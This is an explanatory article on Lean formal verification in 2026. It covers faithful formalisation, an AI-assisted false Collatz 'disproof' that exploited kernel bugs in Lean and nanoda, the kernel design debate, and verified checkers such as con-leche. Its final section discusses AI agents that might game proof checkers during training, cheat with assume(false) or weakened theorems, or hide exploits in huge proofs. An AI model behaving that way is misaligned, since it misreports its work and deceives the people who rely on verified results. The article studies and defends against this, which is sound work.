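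The argument that no translator can be perfect is sound, but it applies to human translators too. It is also weak evidence of how often current models make mistakes on ordinary papers, because mathematicians normally make sure that the objects they define exist. The default value is the more practical concern, since Mathlib's artificial value for ζ(1) caused the same kind of trouble in a statement that experts had written by hand.

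Meta's attempt to formalise 26 textbooks is better evidence about current practice. In spring 2026, the company announced a library of 45,000 Lean declarations, and Lean users soon found serious faults. Bastounis and colleagues quote one user who looked at a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements. The user couldn't find a single one without a fatal error. Another found that the theorems Meta had proved from an algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in Mathlib. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

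These were extreme results, and newer models may do better. But a textbook is also a much harder test than a single famous theorem, because somebody has to check thousands of formal statements against the informal ones, and most of the definitions haven't already been checked by a Mathlib expert.

### Certified but not yet understood

Even when the formal statement matches the theorem exactly, verification doesn't provide most of what mathematicians want from a proof. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman thinks people come to understand a claim by trying to doubt it. For instance, if you try to picture a straight line that crosses a circle at three points, you soon see why no line can.

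Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks, which isn't true of an expert's opinion, so "authority" isn't quite the right word. Friedman is right, though, that running a proof checker doesn't give the insight that comes from working through an argument.

A readable proof has the opposite weakness. On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, one expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models.

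Understanding Alpöge's proof will take longer than checking it did. The shorter version may help, since it is possible to read 76,000 lines. Sernau and colleagues also released a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. By 22 November, Rubinstein had used Claude, Codex and Gemini to draft a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses. It proves none of the thirteen outright, and it refers the reader to the Lean code for some of the missing steps.

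## The false Collatz disproof: errors in the checker itself

Running several proof checkers on one proof, as people did for the Riemann hypothesis, protects against a bug in any one of them. This precaution failed in July 2026, when an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture passed both Lean's proof kernel and an outdated copy of nanoda, the main independent checker, because each had a different bug.

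Lean's developers fixed the proof kernel within an hour of the report. The incident started an argument about how to protect proof assistants, and by October Lean came with two checkers that have correctness proofs.

### One proof, two bugs

The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a simple rule eventually takes every positive whole number to 1. The rule is to halve the number if it is even, and otherwise to triple it and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

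On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, but it exploited a bug in how Lean's kernel handles nested inductive types (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

A programmer defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. A natural number, for example, is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. In a nested inductive type, the type being defined appears inside another type, as when a family tree consists of a person and a list of smaller family trees. Lean's proof kernel skipped the type check on one part of such definitions. Someone who put an expression of the wrong type there could prove `False`, a proposition that should have no proof. Every statement follows from `False`, so the same error could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture too.

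Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, did check the faulty expression in that part of the definition, which Lean's kernel skipped. However, the copy used was a week old and lacked a different check, so it accepted the proof. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and the fix came out a week before anyone reported Lean's.

Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available.

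On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan, who had fuzzed lean-zip in April, reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. A corrected version of Lean came out the same day. According to *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, anyone who reviewed the disproof could see that it cheated, and so could Claude. The three days before the report are therefore not evidence that experts believed it. Kumar had used the bug to publicise his new company, which relies on a different proof checker that he helped write.

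If the faulty definition is written in Lean's ordinary source language, the part of Lean that reads source code reports an error. Kumar's proof avoided that check by using metaprogramming, code that runs inside Lean and can send definitions directly to the proof kernel. De Moura calls suggestions to restrict metaprogramming misguided, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The proof kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions no matter how they reach it.

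Using `comparator` with only the official kernel would not have caught the false proof. It exports the proof and checks it in a fresh process, but the kernel makes the same mistake there. Lean's release notes therefore advised anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

### Other bugs that models found in 2026

Proof-kernel bugs used to be rare. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody found a bug that made Lean 3 accept a false statement during its release history. Lean 4 inherited most of that kernel, but its developers added features such as fast arithmetic on large numbers and direct support for nested inductive types. *Lean4Lean* acknowledges that these changes introduced some bugs.

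In 2026, people began using models to look for such bugs. Searches with Claude found seven in Rocq's proof kernel. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one in Lean, and the developers fixed it on 22 July, three days before Kumar published his disproof. After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the proof kernel with a model specialised in cybersecurity, and they found six more programming mistakes.

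The bugs were not equally serious. Lean's notes for version 4.33 separate those that could make the proof kernel accept a falsehood from those that probably could not. They also state which ones affect `comparator`, and would therefore fool the official kernel even when it rechecks an exported proof:

| Bug in Lean's proof kernel | Could make it accept a falsehood | Affects `comparator` without another checker |
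|---|---|---|
| Hulin's | Yes | No |
| Kumar's | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI search, one bug | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI search, two bugs | Yes | No |
| OpenAI search, one bug | Possibly | No |
| OpenAI search, two bugs | Not known to | No |

All of these bugs required metaprogramming, so an author was unlikely to trigger one by accident. Hulin's bug also required the malicious code to run in the same process as the proof kernel. According to Lean's notes on the fix, such code already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

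### Mistakes in the program and mistakes in the logic

De Moura describes the Collatz bug as a mistake in Lean's implementation, not in its logic. A second checker can catch an implementation mistake but not a flaw in the logic.

One rule of logic lets a checker conclude Q from P and "P implies Q". If a programmer forgets to make the checker compare the two occurrences of P, it will also accept Q from P and "R implies Q", which the rule doesn't allow. This is an implementation bug, and another programmer working from the same rule will probably not repeat it.

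Suppose the logic itself has a wrong rule, one that allows us to conclude P from Q and "P implies Q". Every checker that follows the rule correctly will accept the same false theorems, so running more checkers does not help. Only mathematical work on the logic can show that it has no such flaw.

For Lean, much of this work predates the bugs. *Lean4Lean* cites an earlier proof by its author, Mario Carneiro, that Lean's logic is consistent, meaning that it can't prove `False`. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is still consistent when we add the assumption that certain very large infinite sets exist. It doesn't directly cover Lean 4, because nested inductive types and a new rule about when two data structures are equal changed the theory.

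Some people therefore worried that nested inductive types were unsafe in principle, but Breitner (2026) considers this overblown in *Riemann con leche*. In theory, a nested type can be replaced by several ordinary types that refer to each other, which he always found plausible. He would instead expect bugs in the code that does the replacement, because it has to keep track of many details.

The two kinds of mistake are harder to tell apart when nobody has written the logic down completely. Thomas, a Lean metaprogrammer who co-wrote *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, would like Lean to have a precise mathematical specification, so that its logic isn't just whatever the proof kernel accepts.

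### Paulson's criticism

De Moura concludes that rechecking proofs with an independent program still works. The false disproof needed two different bugs to get through, and users who keep both checkers up to date have the protection they need. Independent rechecking is possible because Lean produces an explicit proof that another program can read in its own process. At a talk in June, Lean's developers had already argued that disagreement between independent checkers "exposes bugs that neither would catch alone".

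Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, disagrees. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), published two days after the fix, he argues that proof assistants don't need to store proofs at all. Robin Milner invented a design about half a century ago in which "theorem" is a protected data type, and only the proof kernel's functions can create values of that type. Each function applies one rule of logic, so any theorem a program has must have come from the rules, and the program can discard the proof steps.

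Paulson makes three objections to Lean's approach:

- Stored proofs use a lot of memory.
- He knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof kernel had passed, and nanoda missed the Collatz error too.
- Systems with stored proofs put too much into the proof kernel. In set theory or the simpler logic of Isabelle, people construct inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic principles, outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction.

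He doesn't claim that Isabelle is free of bugs. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends the HOL Light and HOL4 proof assistants, or Candle, a version of HOL Light that has been proved correct. Candle is the checker that Kumar helped write.

The complaint about memory has some merit. Mathlib's exported proofs take up 5.9 GB, and the largest Lean projects are many times the size of Mathlib. One repository has more than 50 million lines of code. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, admits that the current way of running external checkers doesn't scale to projects this large. The developers plan a more compact file format and checkers that can skip parts they have already checked.

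The second objection was out of date almost immediately. On 1 August, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all six of the mistakes from the OpenAI search. One of them clearly tests Paulson's claim, because it could make the official kernel accept a falsehood even from an exported proof. A user who also ran nanoda would have caught the error.

A deliberate search of the proof kernel found these bugs. None was discovered because nanoda had rejected a theorem that people believed. The results therefore support a narrower claim, that a second checker can catch such errors, but they don't show how often this will matter in ordinary use. The Collatz proof is also weaker evidence for Paulson's view than it looks, since the current version of nanoda already had the missing check.

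Storing proofs helps even when no second program checks them. Three of the bugs in the table could definitely let an invalid proof through the kernel during normal use, but not when the kernel rechecked an exported proof. Milner's design normally leaves no proof to export, so its safety depends more on the programming language and on whatever else runs in the same process.

Paulson's third objection has the most support. Kumar's bug and one from the OpenAI search both involved nested inductive types, one of the features that Lean 4 moved into its proof kernel. But storing proofs didn't require a larger kernel, because Lean 3 also stored proofs and had a smaller one.

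Paulson wondered whether logics like Lean's were expressive enough to build inductive types from simpler ones. Breitner has since shown that Lean's is. His tool, lean-inductive-models, reconstructs any inductive definition from a handful of basic types and generates Lean proofs that the result behaves as it should. Lean's developers are also simplifying the logic itself, partly to make checkers easier to write.

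### A checker that comes with a proof

A second checker makes an undetected bug less likely, but it can't rule one out. A model that can read both programs' source code can look for an invalid proof that both accept, as Kumar's model did. Breitner therefore wanted a checker proven never to accept a false statement.

Carneiro's lean4lean, a long-running attempt at this, is a version of Lean's proof kernel written in Lean, with an unfinished proof that the kernel is correct. Because it follows the official C++ code closely, it had the same Collatz bug. The proof had not yet covered inductive types, and De Moura expects that completing that part would have exposed the bug.

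On 30 July, Breitner first asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify every step in a simpler logic based on sets. If the checker simplified an expression e to e′, it also had to prove that both stood for the same set. If it found that e had type t, it had to prove that the set for e was a member of the set for t. Such a program needs no general proof of correctness, because it produces a separate justification for each theorem it checks. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use, so he abandoned it.

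He then supervised Claude closely as it wrote con-leche, the first Lean checker written in Lean with a completed consistency proof. The proof shows that every collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which assigns a set to every type and a member of that set to every expression of the type. The model assigns the empty set to `False`. A proof of `False` would have to be assigned a member of the empty set, so con-leche can't accept such a proof.

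This rules out implementation bugs like Kumar's. It also resolves the worry about the logic for everything con-leche accepts, because the theorem about con-leche would be false if any rule it used were wrong.

The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so the result doesn't depend on trusting Claude. That kernel has known bugs, but it only has to be right about one fixed proof, and other checkers can recheck it. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean checkers, includes a large test called con-leche, which appears to be this development. Both the official kernel and nanoda accept it. Con-leche also accepts it, but this adds little evidence, because an unsound checker could accept a bad proof of its own soundness.

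People still have to read the theorem, as with any formal statement. Consistency alone is a weak requirement, because a checker that rejected every proof would meet it. Only tests can show that con-leche accepts the proofs people need.

### What the proof still assumes

The theorem assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. A proof in Lean that Lean's logic is consistent has to assume something that Lean can't prove, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

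As with lean-zip, the theorem doesn't cover Lean's compiler or runtime, so a bug there could still produce a wrong verdict. Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche that Breitner made with AI, reduces this risk. Breitner used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. The two programs depend on different compilers and runtimes, so such a bug is very unlikely to make both give the same wrong verdict. But both rely on the same algorithm and consistency theorem, so their agreement is no extra evidence that the theorem has the right meaning.

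Since version 4.35, Lean has come with nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The command `lake check --paranoid` exports a project and runs all four on it, together with the official kernel and a version of that kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory.

### Speed on Mathlib

The consistency proof doesn't make con-leche slow. In October, de Moura reported that it checked all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using 0.69 times as many processor instructions as the official kernel. By late November it needed only half as many, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's results:

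| Checker | Computed time for Mathlib | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| con-ron | 9.55 minutes | 4.2 GB |
| nanoda | 16.0 minutes | 5.9 GB |
| con-leche | 17.0 minutes | 4.9 GB |
| Official kernel | 33.7 minutes | 9.9 GB |
| lean4lean | 40.3 minutes | 9.9 GB |

The site calculates these times from instruction counts, assuming six billion instructions a second and no gain from running several threads at once, so con-leche's 17 minutes here doesn't contradict the 100 seconds in October. The fastest checker on the site, nano-lean, takes 63 seconds by the same measure, but the site lists no consistency proof for it.

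Con-leche and con-ron can't process every proof. Each declined three of the site's 97 invalid proofs and six of its 150 valid ones, and judged the rest correctly. One of the files they declined was the Lean development for Amazon's Cedar language, so a company that uses it would have to rely on other checkers for now.

Lean4lean rejected all the invalid proofs but also seven valid ones, including a large test named after the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. Rejecting a valid proof is safer than accepting an invalid one, but a rejection by one checker isn't enough to show that a proof is wrong. Someone has to find out why the checkers disagree. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, lean4lean probably shares some bugs with the official kernel because it is derived from it, so its agreement with that kernel is weaker evidence than nanoda's.

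### Whether agents exploit these bugs on their own

Most worryingly, an agent with a hard theorem to prove might look for a bug in the checker instead of a proof. Training on the checker's results could encourage this, because a false proof that passes earns the same reward as a valid one.

Breitner wrote on 3 December 2026 that he had not yet seen this happen in Lean. Every agent he knew of that had tried to exploit a Lean bug had been explicitly asked to. The apparent exceptions were publicity stunts in which someone made the agent look sneaky.

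Agents also cheat in simpler ways, such as using `assume(false)` or weakening a theorem, but these don't require a bug in the checker, and the routine checks can catch them. Breitner's observation is also limited to what he has seen, and companies don't publish everything that happens during training. Max, who co-wrote *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, says it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its Lean bugs by looking for them or discovered some when a model cheated. De Moura's account of a model specialised in cybersecurity suggests a deliberate search.

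Max and Thomas have a $256 bet. Max wins if, within a year of their post, a flawed AI-generated Lean proof passes `comparator`, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it publicly, and nobody discovers the flaw for at least 48 hours. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the formal statement. Kumar's disproof would not have counted, since reviewers could easily see the cheat.

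Thomas expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks the Lean community will notice them quickly. Code that bypasses Lean's usual checks has to call distinctive functions, which a text search can often find. Reviewers can also convert every definition in a suspicious proof back into ordinary source code and see whether Lean still accepts it. The faulty definition in the Collatz disproof fails this test. Thomas is less confident about very large proofs, because a model could hide a small exploit in 100 million lines.
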